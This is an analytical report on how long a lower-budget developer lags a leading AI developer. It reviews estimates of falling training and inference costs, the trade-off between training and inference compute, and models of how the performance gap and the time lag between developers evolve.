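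Errors in the compute estimates are a worse problem for this method than for most, because a model with underestimated compute goes straight onto the line, while one with overestimated compute usually has no effect. Early versions of the analysis gave rates around 200-fold until Scher found mistakes in the entries for two small models. He checked the most important models by hand, but says noise remains.

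Developers may also tune later models to the benchmarks, or train them on data that includes the test questions, so that a small new model matches an old one on the test but performs worse in use. Scher agreed that these were important limitations. The index also includes recent tests of tool use, which hardly any developers were training for in 2023, so older models look weaker than they would on tests from their own time. He argued that people in 2026 will care about what models can do for them in 2026. He conceded that this differs from how cheaply someone could reproduce an older model's abilities, which is what the bound concerns.

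Reasoning models raise a different difficulty because they work through a problem at length before answering, which improves their scores without much extra training compute but moves part of the cost to inference. Scher replied that the training gains are still real, as were the gains when the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced older designs. He added that inference is cheap for the purposes that worry him, citing a study in which language models wrote working cyber exploits for about $24 each. The commenter answered that the cost of running models does matter for the more demanding tasks at the edge of what they can usefully do.

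Scher's overall estimate of 20-fold was just above his median and well below his headline figure. The commenter expected progress slower than 20-fold but agreed that threefold was too low.

### What the gains consist of

Anson Ho, first author on both the 2024 and 2025 papers, reviewed the estimates for Epoch AI in February 2026. He thought the evidence was poor but that the rate was fast anyway. One of his papers had assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given date, and a critic, Parker Whitfill, had shown him that the true growth rate might therefore be up to nine times slower. Fits to the models that used the least compute can also give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and around a fifth of the compute, which annualizes to a factor of 5^12, or over 200 million.

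Ho believed the gain was "several times a year" because different approaches, including simple comparisons, agreed on it. For example, OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and did far better on a general knowledge test, which implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year. When he included the later stages of training, he guessed the gain was around tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

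A rate like that is hard to explain by better algorithms alone. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so at tenfold a year the second should be about a million times more efficient, yet their designs are not so different. Ho, who credits the idea largely to the researcher Beren Millidge, argues that most of the gain came from better data. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered, expert-written and synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want a model to do, and they spend billions of dollars on it. Synthetic data and distillation can save a great deal of compute, partly because the usual estimates leave out the training run that produced the small model's teacher.

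Leaving out the cost of training the teacher model may be right for a follower that can get a stronger model's outputs cheaply, since the follower doesn't pay for that training run. For a follower with no access to a strong model, g is lower than the measured rate. Ho was not fully convinced that data explains the whole decline in cost, because some studies that try to exclude distilled models still find fast rates.

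His second explanation is the scale of training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares older and newer model designs in training runs of several sizes. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the design it replaced, grew from 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. By extrapolation, the total gain from newer methods exceeds 20,000-fold at 10^23 FLOP. Switching to the Transformer accounts for 72% of the measured gains on a logarithmic scale, and correcting the balance between model size and data accounts for most of the rest. At 10^16 FLOP, ten years of progress may have produced only about a 20-fold gain, less than the gain from cheaper chips.

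Ho cautions that the experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, so the largest figures are extrapolations across five orders of magnitude. If the pattern holds, a developer with small training runs gains less from the same discoveries than a developer with large ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that the standard statistical model is misspecified if new methods help mainly at large scale. The model treats algorithmic progress as whatever training compute fails to explain, so it would count part of the effect of more compute as better methods.

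Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, thinks most of the threefold figure comes from the Transformer's advantage growing with model size. Suppose the industry switched to the Transformer in 2018 and then changed only the size of its models, and the Transformer's advantage grew tenfold with size by 2025. The 2024 method would report a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those seven years, even though the algorithms stayed the same.

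He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm, apart from the Transformer and the later correction, add up to perhaps less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. Better data has clearly helped, but he can't say by how much. Making software run well on particular hardware matters for cost, but the gains are limited because software can't use more than 100% of a chip's capacity. Reasoning and other new kinds of training gave models new abilities, which he doesn't think a rate of efficiency describes well.

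Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small model that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, whereas GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. Byrnes splits this into 6-fold for cheaper hardware, 5-fold for learning algorithms, 2.5-fold for software optimisation and 8-fold for data. These factors multiply to 600, but they are guesses. Without the hardware factor, the cost fell 100-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year.

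This catch-up spans a much longer period than any in the MIRI data, and it was much slower. If the compute needed to match GPT-2's abilities had fallen 20-fold a year, it would have fallen more than a billionfold over this period. The project may not have used the least compute possible, and the scale effect may explain some of the difference because GPT-2 was tiny by current standards. Even so, the result makes a constant 20-fold annual decline over many years hard to believe.

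Byrnes says he has never trained a language model, and commenters disputed his numbers. One listed more than a dozen techniques that the newer Chinese models use but that the experiments behind his account had not covered. The commenter thought one of these, a training method called Muon, was worth a factor of two by itself. In response, Byrnes raised his figure for core algorithms from 3–5-fold to 10-fold. Another commenter thought that catch-up had been slow a few years ago and had since become very fast. That would reconcile nanochat with Scher's lines, but it would also mean that nobody should expect the recent rate to continue.

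### A forecast and newer estimates

The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 and used an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. To make his estimate testable, Scher predicted that a year later the least compute needed to train a model that scores 65 would be about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth as much, with an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24. The commenter who had objected to the outliers predicted 3 × 10^23, about a thirteenth as much, with an interval from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24.

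The date has passed, and nobody seems to have published a result. Epoch AI's running list of its work on the subject, *AI software progress*, has no new estimate of the rate after Ho's February review. The forecast is also harder to settle now because Artificial Analysis has changed its index. The best two models scored 53 when the index moved to version 4.3 in September 2026, according to *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3*, so a score of 65 is no longer comparable to a 65 in 2025. Someone would have to run the old tests on the small models of 2026. Even then, the outcome might not favour either forecaster, because the commenter's whole interval lies inside Scher's.

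Mertens and colleagues' data are better for testing why the estimates differ, because they yield three rates from one set of models. Progress that all developers shared made compute 7.5 times more effective between early 2023 and late 2024, or three to four times more effective each year. The 50-fold fall among the major developers took at most 26 months, or about sixfold a year. With small developers included, the fall was close to 8,000-fold, or about 60-fold a year.

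Those are roughly the three figures in the older literature, and here they differ because each counts a different follower: the typical developer, the most efficient of ten large developers, or the most efficient of all developers. The last choice is risky. Even among one developer's models, those at the 90th percentile turned compute into benchmark scores 41 times more efficiently than those at the 10th. With that much variation, the most efficient of several hundred models is likely to be a specialized model, a lucky result or a data error. It may also be a real advance, and the data can't distinguish between these possibilities.

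*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) points towards slower progress. It uses about 7,000 models and model versions to estimate the score that a good model reaches with a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of six benchmarks, curves fitted to earlier models still described later ones with an error below 2%, so the typical good model of a later year did not need much less compute to reach the same score. On mathematics, the attainable score kept rising. However, the error measures how many later models beat the curve, not by how much, so it could stay low even if a few models needed far less compute, and a follower needs only one such model to catch up with less compute.

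Recent papers still use very different estimates. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites a range from 3- to 60-fold. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates into about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. His main input is the compute needed to run a model, not to train one, so his figure is only indirect evidence on g. He notes that existing estimates differ by an order of magnitude.

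### The lag for a tenfold ratio

All these rates concern compute, so the table gives the lag for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in training compute (range) | Lag in months (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 (1.8–5.3) | 25 (17–47) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6 (1–50) | 15 (7 to no limit) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, direct method | 10 (2–400) | 12 (5–40) |
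| Epoch AI, February 2026 | 10 (2–50) | 12 (7–40) |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 10 |
| MIRI, overall view | 20 (2–200) | 9 (5–40) |
| MIRI, weighted average | 57 | 7 |

If the ratio of ten is in dollars and the follower can buy current chips, cheaper hardware multiplies each rate by about 1.4. The lag is then 19 months for an original rate of 3, 13 months for 6, 8 months for 20 and 6 months for 57.

The central estimates since 2025 therefore put the lag between 7 and 15 months. This range is narrower than the range of rates because the formula uses their logarithms. A follower that can train on a stronger model's outputs and needs only similar benchmark scores belongs near the short end, while one that must build the same ability from its own data may need 15 months or more.

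The fast rates come mostly from lines that span 7 to 29 months, so a lag of about a year is within the period they cover. Longer lags require extrapolation. An individual with a hundred-thousandth of the leader's compute would wait 46 months if the requirement kept falling 20-fold a year, and about 18 years if it fell at the pace seen from GPT-2 to nanochat.

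## Inference costs as a second limit on the follower

The bound on training cost gives only the earliest date a follower could own a model as capable as the leader's. The follower may need longer before it can afford to run that model as much as it wants, because inference costs money with every use.

### The two-part bound

The algebra for training works for inference too. Call the spending ratio and rate of decline for training R_train and g_train. R_run is what the follower's planned use would have cost on the day the leader first reached the capability, divided by what the follower can spend on running the model. g_run is the factor by which the cost of that use falls in a year. The follower has to afford both training and inference, so its lag is whichever time is longer:

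T = max( ln R_train / ln g_train , ln R_run / ln g_run )

If the follower could have paid for its planned use on the first day, R_run is 1 or less and inference costs add nothing to the lag.

Suppose the leader spends $1 billion to train a system that at first costs $100 per task to run. The follower has $100 million for training and $10 million a year for inference. Training costs fall tenfold a year and inference costs sevenfold. Running 200,000 tasks a year would at first cost the follower $20 million, twice its inference budget, but it could afford them after about 4 months. It can't afford the training run until month 12, so training costs determine the lag.

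If the same follower wants to run 10 million tasks a year, they would cost $1 billion at first, a hundred times its inference budget. It can still afford the training run after 12 months, but it can't afford the tasks until 28 months, so inference costs determine its lag. If it wanted to run only 700,000 tasks a year, it could afford both the training run and the tasks after 12 months.

These cases assume that the follower keeps separate budgets for training and inference. A follower that is waiting for inference to get cheaper has no reason to train in month 12, because the same run would cost about $4 million by month 28. It could spend the rest of its training budget on inference. If it pools the $110 million to pay for training and a year's use, it can afford the 10 million tasks after 17 months instead of 28. When a follower can move money between the two budgets, the formula gives a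 true lower bound on the wait only if both ratios use the combined budget. Here, that lower bound is 14 months.

### Price per token and cost per task

Finding g_run from published prices is difficult because companies usually charge by the token, a short piece of text such as a word or part of one, rather than by the task. The cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the model uses.

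If the price per token falls tenfold but newer models use four times as many tokens for the same task, the task becomes only 2.5 times cheaper. Reasoning models made this a common problem, because they can have a lower price per token than an older model but use so many more tokens that each task costs more. Estimating g_run from token prices while tokens per task are rising overstates how fast inference gets cheaper, and so understates the lag.

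According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the price per token for the same performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Epoch AI later decided that this decline wasn't ideal evidence for the cost of using a model, partly because the analysis didn't account for reasoning models.

The number of tokens needed for a task can also fall. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting needed about 5 million. The total cost fell only about threefold because GPT-5.2 cost more per token. Anyone tracking only token prices would have wrongly concluded that the work had become more expensive.

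Epoch AI wrote the essay in reply to Toby Ord, who had argued that recent training methods improve models mainly by letting them make good use of longer outputs. Ord thought this would place a lasting burden on users, since developers can't spread the cost of inference over many users. Epoch AI agreed that the first users of a capability may pay a lot, but expected the burden to be temporary because the cost of reaching a fixed capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years.

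### How fast the cost of a task falls

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the cost of whole benchmarks. They took the lowest token prices for each model from archived pages of Artificial Analysis between April 2024 and November 2025, and multiplied them by the number of tokens that Epoch AI had recorded when it tested the model. Their three benchmarks were GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software). They then fitted the equation

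log P = β0 + β1 logit(S) + β2 t

where P is the cost of running the benchmark, S is the score and t is the date. The logit, ln(S / (1 − S)), stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a further point is harder to gain. β2 gives the rate at which the cost changes when the score stays the same. The main results leave out any model that an earlier one beat on both score and cost, since a buyer who cares about price would have no reason to choose it.

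| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost, all models (90% interval) | Open-weight models only |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold (2.4–11.5) | 4.6-fold (2.2–9.6) |
| Mock AIME | 11.7-fold (5.3–25.9) | 4.7-fold (1.9–11.3) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold (0.7–32) | too few models |

The SWE-bench estimate is based on 13 data points, and its interval includes the possibility of no decline. Adding back the excluded models slows the estimated declines to 3.8-fold for GPQA Diamond and 7-fold for AIME.

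For a follower that trains and runs its own model, the right-hand column is probably the better guide. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so competition keeps its price close to the cost of the chips. Closed-model prices also include the developer's profit margin. Part of the fall in the middle column comes from shrinking margins, which doesn't help a follower that runs its own model. Gundlach and colleagues also removed the effect of cheaper hardware from the open-weight figures, which left about a threefold yearly gain from better methods.

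Other estimates are higher. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares scores with total costs on two coding benchmarks and finds that the cost of reaching a given score halves about every two months, or falls roughly 64-fold a year. Reaching GPT-4's score on one of them, WeirdML, cost about $0.60 with GPT-4 itself and later $0.0014 with an open model from Meta. The analysis also cites earlier estimates by Epoch AI, which range from 9- to 900-fold a year depending on the task.

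In September 2026, Epoch AI published a new estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. For the study, Luke Emberson and David Roodman found the cheapest model that could reach each score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games since 2023, counting all the tokens it used. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese news article about the study, gives an example from GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's o3 reached a certain score for about $0.30 a question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004, about 725 times less.

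The cost of a given capability falls more slowly as the capability ages. On average across the five benchmarks, the cost fell 66% a quarter when a model first reached a score and 32% a quarter two years later, equivalent to about 75-fold and 5-fold a year. If the rate slows evenly between those two points on a logarithmic scale and then stays at 32%, the first tenfold fall takes about 7 months, the second 9 and the third 16. A follower whose planned use costs ten times its budget would then catch up sooner than at a constant 13-fold yearly rate, while one whose planned use costs a thousand times its budget would take about 32 months in either case.

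The early rate may overstate how quickly a follower's costs fall, though. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, the study's possible explanation is that sellers can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors arrive. The price would then fall faster than the cost of providing the service. Emberson and Roodman also warn that developers may train models specifically for the benchmarks.

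Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower fall in the price per token. His index covers list prices for text and code models from January 2025 to July 2026, and it uses a hedonic regression, the method statisticians use to adjust computer prices for quality. The equation is

log p = α + β θ + δ

where p is a model's price per token, θ is its capability, estimated from many benchmarks, and δ is a separate term for each month. The change in δ is the change in price at a fixed capability. It fell 0.51 a year in logarithms, which is about 40%, or 1.7-fold, with a range from 10% to 59%. Nearly all of the decline came from new models entering the market at prices close to those of weaker ones, while existing models cut their prices by only 7% a year. The index did not fall at all between January and July 2026.

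That average includes models that a buyer seeking the lowest price would ignore, but Zhu also tracked the price of the cheapest model above each of two fixed capability levels. That price fell about 1.6-fold a year at the lower level and 2.3-fold at the higher one. These rates are far below 13-fold, partly because they cover a later period and exclude any savings from using fewer tokens, though it is unclear how much each difference contributes.

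Zhu's data can't settle how fast the cost of a task fell. In the November revision of his paper, he withdrew the result for price per completed task that he had reported in August 2026. His three estimates now range from a rise of 0.79 a year in logarithms to a fall of 0.48, and none differs reliably from zero. He had token counts only from the summer of 2026 and applied them to every earlier month. His sample also included only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's cost frontier, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the 13-fold figure.

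For a follower whose planned use initially costs ten times its budget, the lag is 11 months if inference costs fall 13-fold a year and 17 months if they fall fivefold. If costs fell only as fast as Zhu's index, the lag would be four and a half years.

### Rising costs at the frontier

The cost of reaching a fixed score falls over time, but the cost of reaching the best available score keeps rising. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best model at the time on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the progress over time was associated with higher spending on inference. The cost of a new record can rise even as tokens get cheaper. If the price of inference falls tenfold but the next small gain in score takes a hundred times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the last.

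This affects R_run in the same way that growing training budgets affect R_train. If each year's new capability initially costs three times as much to run as the previous year's did, and costs then fall sevenfold a year, a follower with a fixed inference budget falls behind by an extra 7 months for each year of the leader's progress. If the initial cost rises 18-fold each year instead, the follower falls behind by an extra 18 months.

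*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a different explanation for rising costs per task in general, which is that models now complete larger tasks, and these take more compute. That can't explain the increase Gundlach and colleagues found, because their benchmark questions stayed the same, but it does apply to comparisons with human work. Redwood Research estimates that current frontier models cost roughly 3% as much as a human on the longest tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate, and that this share has not grown.

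A business that replaces paid work at 3% of its cost can fund inference from the savings. Its inference budget grows with its use, so R_run may never exceed 1. The inference limit matters more for followers whose use brings in no money, such as academics or public agencies with fixed budgets.

### Trading training for inference

This report has so far treated training and inference as separate limits, but a developer can spend more on one to save on the other. As a rough example, the newer of the two Alibaba models that Scher compared needed far less training compute than the older one but cost far more to run.

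Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, studied several ways to make this exchange. A small model can do better if it writes out its reasoning, or if it produces many answers and the developer keeps the best one. Game-playing systems can search through more possible moves. In the other direction, a developer can train a small model on far more data than usual, or remove the parameters that matter least and retrain what remains. Either raises the cost of training and makes the finished model cheaper to run. How much inference it takes to replace training depends on the task:

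| Kind of task | Reduction in training compute | Increase in inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't need specific facts or narrow skills | about 10-fold | 10- to 100-fold |
| Tasks with several reasoning steps, or that split into easier parts | about 100-fold | 100- to 1,000-fold |
| Tasks with answers that are cheap to check and many attempts in parallel | 1,000- to 10,000-fold | 100,000- to 1,000,000-fold |

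Villalobos and Atkinson had seen trade-offs as large as those in the last row only in programming problems and formal mathematical proofs, where a computer can check each attempt.

### What the trade saves

A simple model, which is an illustration and comes from no source, shows how much a follower might save. Suppose that training the leader's system costs C and running it costs c per task. The follower trains a smaller model for C/k and makes up for the difference with k times as much inference, so each task costs ck. For N tasks, the total cost is:

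C/k + ckN

Increasing k makes training cheaper and inference more expensive. The total is lowest when its derivative with respect to k is zero, so that C/k² = cN and therefore:

k = √(C / (cN))

Suppose the follower can divide its training cost, C, by k if it accepts an inference cost per task, c, that is k times higher. The total cost of doing N tasks is lowest when the follower spends the same amount, √(CcN), on training and on inference, so the total is 2√(CcN). If C is $1 billion, c is $1 and N is 100,000, then the best k is 100, and the follower spends $10 million on training and $10 million on inference, or $20 million in all. Without the trade, it would spend $1 billion on training and $100,000 on inference.

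In the model, a k-fold saving in training takes k times as much inference, which is the most favourable rate in the table's first two rows. At the least favourable rate for ordinary language tasks, a 10-fold saving in training takes 100 times as much inference, so the cost per task grows with k². The cheapest choice is then a training run about 17 times smaller, for a total of about $88 million. If shrinking the training run more than 10-fold loses abilities that extra inference can't restore, the total is at least $100 million. The follower still pays only about a tenth of the full price.

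Villalobos and Atkinson wrote before reasoning models appeared, and some of their evidence for the trade between training and inference compute came from image classifiers and the board game Hex. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* provides a newer test on GPQA Diamond. Models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed roughly 111,000 tokens to reach a score of 70%, while models trained with 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. That is about 14 times as many tokens, although MIRI puts the increase at 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold. Either number fits the first row of the table, but the test covers only a tenfold difference in training compute and a single benchmark. The smaller models should also use less compute per token. By Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb, the compute for a single inference is close to the square root of the training compute, so a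 model with a tenth of the training compute would need about a third as much per token.

A follower can't make up for having a small model by running it for longer if the model can't do the task at all. Epoch AI points out that more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets a reward for success, has let models do things that no amount of extra inference had made possible. Epoch AI also suspects that models below some size can't have strong general abilities as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own.

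When reasoning models determine the measured rate at which training compute falls, that rate already includes some of this trade. Using it for g_train and then applying the trade separately counts part of the gain twice and makes the estimated lag too short.

### Occasional and large-scale use

The number of tasks affects the lag far more when a follower can make this trade. The table gives illustrative lags for a follower with a total budget of $10 million. It assumes that the leader's system initially costs $1 billion to train and $1 per task to run, and that training costs fall tenfold a year and inference costs sevenfold. With the one-for-one trade, the total cost falls about 8.4-fold a year, which is the square root of 10 × 7.

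| Number of tasks | Cheapest total cost at first | Lag with the trade | Lag without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $20 million | 4 months | 24 months |
| 10 million | $200 million | 17 months | 24 months |
| 1 billion | $2 billion | 30 months | 30 months |

The follower gains most from trading training for inference when it has few tasks to do. At a billion tasks it gains nothing, because it would spend all the money it saved on training on inference. With the less favourable exchange rate, in which cost per task grows with k², the lag is 12 months for 100,000 tasks and 20 months for 10 million.

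Villalobos and Atkinson expected the same pattern among the leading companies. A company that serves millions of customers wants each answer to be cheap, so it offers models that use little inference. It would keep more capable versions that use a lot of inference inside the company or offer them to a few customers. A follower could also run a smaller model with a lot of inference and match the leader's public system on a limited number of tasks, but it could not offer this as a mass-market service.

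A shortage of chips would widen the difference. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, from May 2026, predicts that demand for inference will soon outgrow supply if current trends continue, especially for agents that process long documents and histories. The price of frontier access would then rise, and everyday users would move to smaller models. But supply is also growing quickly. In November, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. A follower that needs a few thousand answers can probably find the chips either way, but one that wants to serve millions of people has to compete with the leader for them.

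Some harmful uses would need only a few thousand answers. A working cyber exploit cost $24 in the study that Scher cited. At that price, a thousand exploits would cost $24,000, so inference costs would hardly delay an attacker that already had a capable enough model. Occasional use of a capability should therefore spread well before large-scale use does.

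## Why the performance gap can close while the lag grows

The bound gives the time a follower needs to reach a capability, but not how much worse its system is in the meantime. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, a 2025 workshop paper, Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson of MIT calculate that difference and argue that a developer whose budget never grows will end up with nearly the same performance as a leader whose budget grows exponentially.

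### Diminishing returns to training compute

They measure performance by loss, which rises whenever a language model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next in a text. Loss falls predictably as training compute grows:

L = A C^(−α) + L0

Here C is effective compute, and L0 is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α sets how fast the removable part shrinks. The paper uses A = 1070, L0 = 1.7 and α = 0.155, based on the "Chinchilla" scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022. With that exponent, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining removable loss, so each further tenfold increase brings a smaller improvement.

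Both developers start with $1,000, enough for about 10^20 operations. The follower spends the same amount every year, while the leader's spending grows by g_i = 3.57. Hardware improves by g_h = 1.4 a year and algorithms by g_alg = 2.8, and both developers benefit equally. The follower's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold. When we subtract the leader's loss from the follower's, L0 cancels:

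ΔL = A C0^(−α) × [(g_h g_alg)^(−αt) − (g_h g_alg g_i)^(−αt)]

C0 is the starting compute and t is the number of years since the two budgets were equal. The gap starts at zero and opens as the leader pulls ahead. Later it closes, because both terms in the brackets shrink towards zero. It is widest when the two developers' losses are falling at the same speed, which is when

ln(g_h g_alg) × (g_h g_alg)^(−αt) = ln(g_h g_alg g_i) × (g_h g_alg g_i)^(−αt)

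Collecting the powers of t on one side leaves g_i^(αt) = ln(g_h g_alg g_i) / ln(g_h g_alg), and so:

t_peak = (1 / (α ln g_i)) × ln[ln(g_h g_alg g_i) / ln(g_h g_alg)]

With the paper's values, the follower's loss starts to fall faster than the leader's after about 3.3 years, even though the leader is by then spending 70 times as much.

The number of years to the peak doesn't depend on the starting budget, but the calendar date does, because t = 0 is the year when that budget was enough to train the best model. For $1,000 that was 2017, which puts the peak in 2020. For the $25,000 to $50,000 that GPT-2 cost in 2019, the peak falls in the early to mid 2020s. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a research brief on the paper, the biggest advantages of models with huge budgets may already have arrived. That holds for followers with budgets this small, but if a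 follower could match the frontier in 2025 and then stopped raising its budget, the gap would widen until about 2028.

The peak date is sensitive to α. Under the older scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, α is 0.057, and the paper puts the peak at about 10 years (the formula gives 9). A smaller α makes the gap grow and shrink more slowly, but the maximum gap is 24% of the removable loss that both developers started with, whatever α is.

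### The lag between the same two developers

As before, the follower covers only about six months of the leader's progress each year. The exact share is ln 3.9 / ln 14, or 0.52, so the lag is always 0.48 of the time elapsed. The table is an illustration using the paper's values.

| Years since equal budgets | Leader's spending | Gap in loss | Lag | Follower's removable loss, as a multiple of the leader's |
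|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.12 | 6 months | 1.2 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.20 | 1.6 years | 1.9 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.18 | 2.4 years | 2.7 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.09 | 4.8 years | 7 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.03 | 7.2 years | 19 |

The trend can't continue much beyond the last row. By year 20 the leader would be spending $113 trillion on a training run, roughly what the world economy produces in a year.

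Between years 5 and 15 the lag triples while the gap in loss shrinks by four-fifths. Both happen because the loss curve flattens. The follower falls further behind in time each year, but the leader's loss drops by less over that lag. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson find that if the leader's investment stopped growing after five years, the gap in loss would hardly change, because the leader is already on the flat part of the curve. The lag, however, would settle at 4.7 years instead of growing without limit.

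A customer choosing between the two developers' products would care about the performance gap, if usefulness tracks loss. A government that wants to know when a particular capability will spread needs the lag, counted from the day the leader reaches that capability to the day the follower does. The follower takes 1.93 times as long as the leader to reach any given loss, so it matches the leader's year-5 system in year 9.7 and the leader's year-10 system in year 19.3.

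The difference between the performance gap and the lag matters for what the paper calls the "governance window", a period in which a few large organisations are far ahead and regulators can concentrate on them. Lynch told MIT Sloan, "You can't expect the largest models to stay significantly more powerful for long." In the model, that is true of loss, but each new capability stays out of the follower's reach for longer than the one before, so the window for each new capability is longer. The governance window closes in practice only if the capabilities that arrive with the last small reductions in loss are unimportant.

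Assuming that both developers benefit equally from better algorithms also favours the follower. All three researchers later contributed to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, whose experiments suggest that algorithms improve much more slowly for small training runs, at a rate closer to that of hardware. If the follower's algorithms improve only 1.4-fold a year while the leader's still improve 2.8-fold, the gap in loss peaks after 4.5 years instead of 3.3 and is about twice as large, and the lag is three-quarters of the time elapsed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an explanation more favourable to small developers. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they kept making their runs larger, in which case there may be methods for small runs that few people have looked for.

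### Running a model on a fixed budget

Many users don't want to train anything, so *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* separately models someone who can pay one cent per million tokens and runs the best system available at that price. It assumes that a token's cost is proportional to the system's size, and that the effective size a user can afford grows ninefold a year. That rate is the slowest of the price trends Epoch AI had measured, and the paper uses it partly to exclude price cuts caused by competition.

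If inference gets ten times cheaper, the user can run a system ten times as large. Under the Chinchilla law, training that system takes a hundred times as much compute, because the training data grows along with the model. The effective training compute behind the user's system grows by 9² × 2.8, or about 227-fold a year, against 14-fold for the leader. The performance gap shrinks quickly, reaching zero once the user can afford to run the leader's best system.

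The user gains on the leader only if prices fall more than about 2.2-fold a year, the rate above which the square of the yearly price decline, times 2.8, is more than 14. Epoch AI's 13-fold estimate for whole tasks is far above that threshold, but Zhu's index of list prices, at 1.7-fold, is below it. The user also needs someone else to train the large system and offer it for sale, so the model describes customers better than it describes rival developers.

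The paper's evidence from real systems comes from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard as of May 2025. The gap between the best MMLU-Pro score overall and the best score among systems costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had shrunk quickly. The researchers had no comparable data for training budgets, so they used parameter count as a rough substitute for training compute, which limited them to open models. On that measure the gap looked constant or growing, and they called the data inconclusive.

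Systems with 7 billion parameters were at the frontier around 2023, so the formula predicts that their gap will be widest around 2027. The gap was still open in 2025, which fits that forecast, but the largest gap the researchers observed was in 2023–2024, earlier than the formula predicts.

### What a small difference in loss is worth

The argument for convergence holds only if a small difference in loss means a small difference in what the systems can do. To test this, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson fitted an S-shaped curve relating loss to scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The gap in scores rose and fell in the same way as the gap in loss. They also considered tasks that need several correct answers in a row. If the chance of one correct answer is s, the chance of p correct answers is s^p. The more answers a task needed, the longer the leader's advantage lasted,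 although its peak was lower. The peak was lower because no system in their fit scored above 80%, so none could complete more than 33% of five-answer tasks.

They also calculated how much text an ideal observer would need to tell, with a 5% chance of error, which of two systems predicts the text better. The number of tokens needed is about 2.65 divided by the gap in loss. For the developers in the table, that is 13 tokens at the peak, 30 in year 10 and about 80 in year 15. The researchers take this rise as a sign that the systems become hard to tell apart, but 80 tokens is only a short paragraph. A human reader would need far more text, because the ideal observer sees the probability that each system gave to every token.

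Their group came back to the problem a year later. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, divide measures of performance into "meek" ones, on which the gap eventually disappears, and "mighty" ones, on which it doesn't. Suppose P(C) is the performance that a developer gets from effective compute C, and more compute never makes it worse. P is meek if, for any two growth rates b > a > 1,

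P(b^t C0) − P(a^t C0) → 0 as t → ∞

Any measure with an upper limit is meek, because both developers end up close to the same limit. If a measure has no upper limit and grows steadily, it is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C.

The double logarithm appears because the leader's log C grows in proportion to t log b and the follower's in proportion to t log a. Their ratio settles at a constant, 1.93 with the values above, and taking a second logarithm turns that constant ratio into a constant difference. The gap therefore never closes when measured in log log C, or on any measure that grows faster. For example, the capability scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* rises in proportion to log C, so the two developers would move apart on it by the same amount every year.

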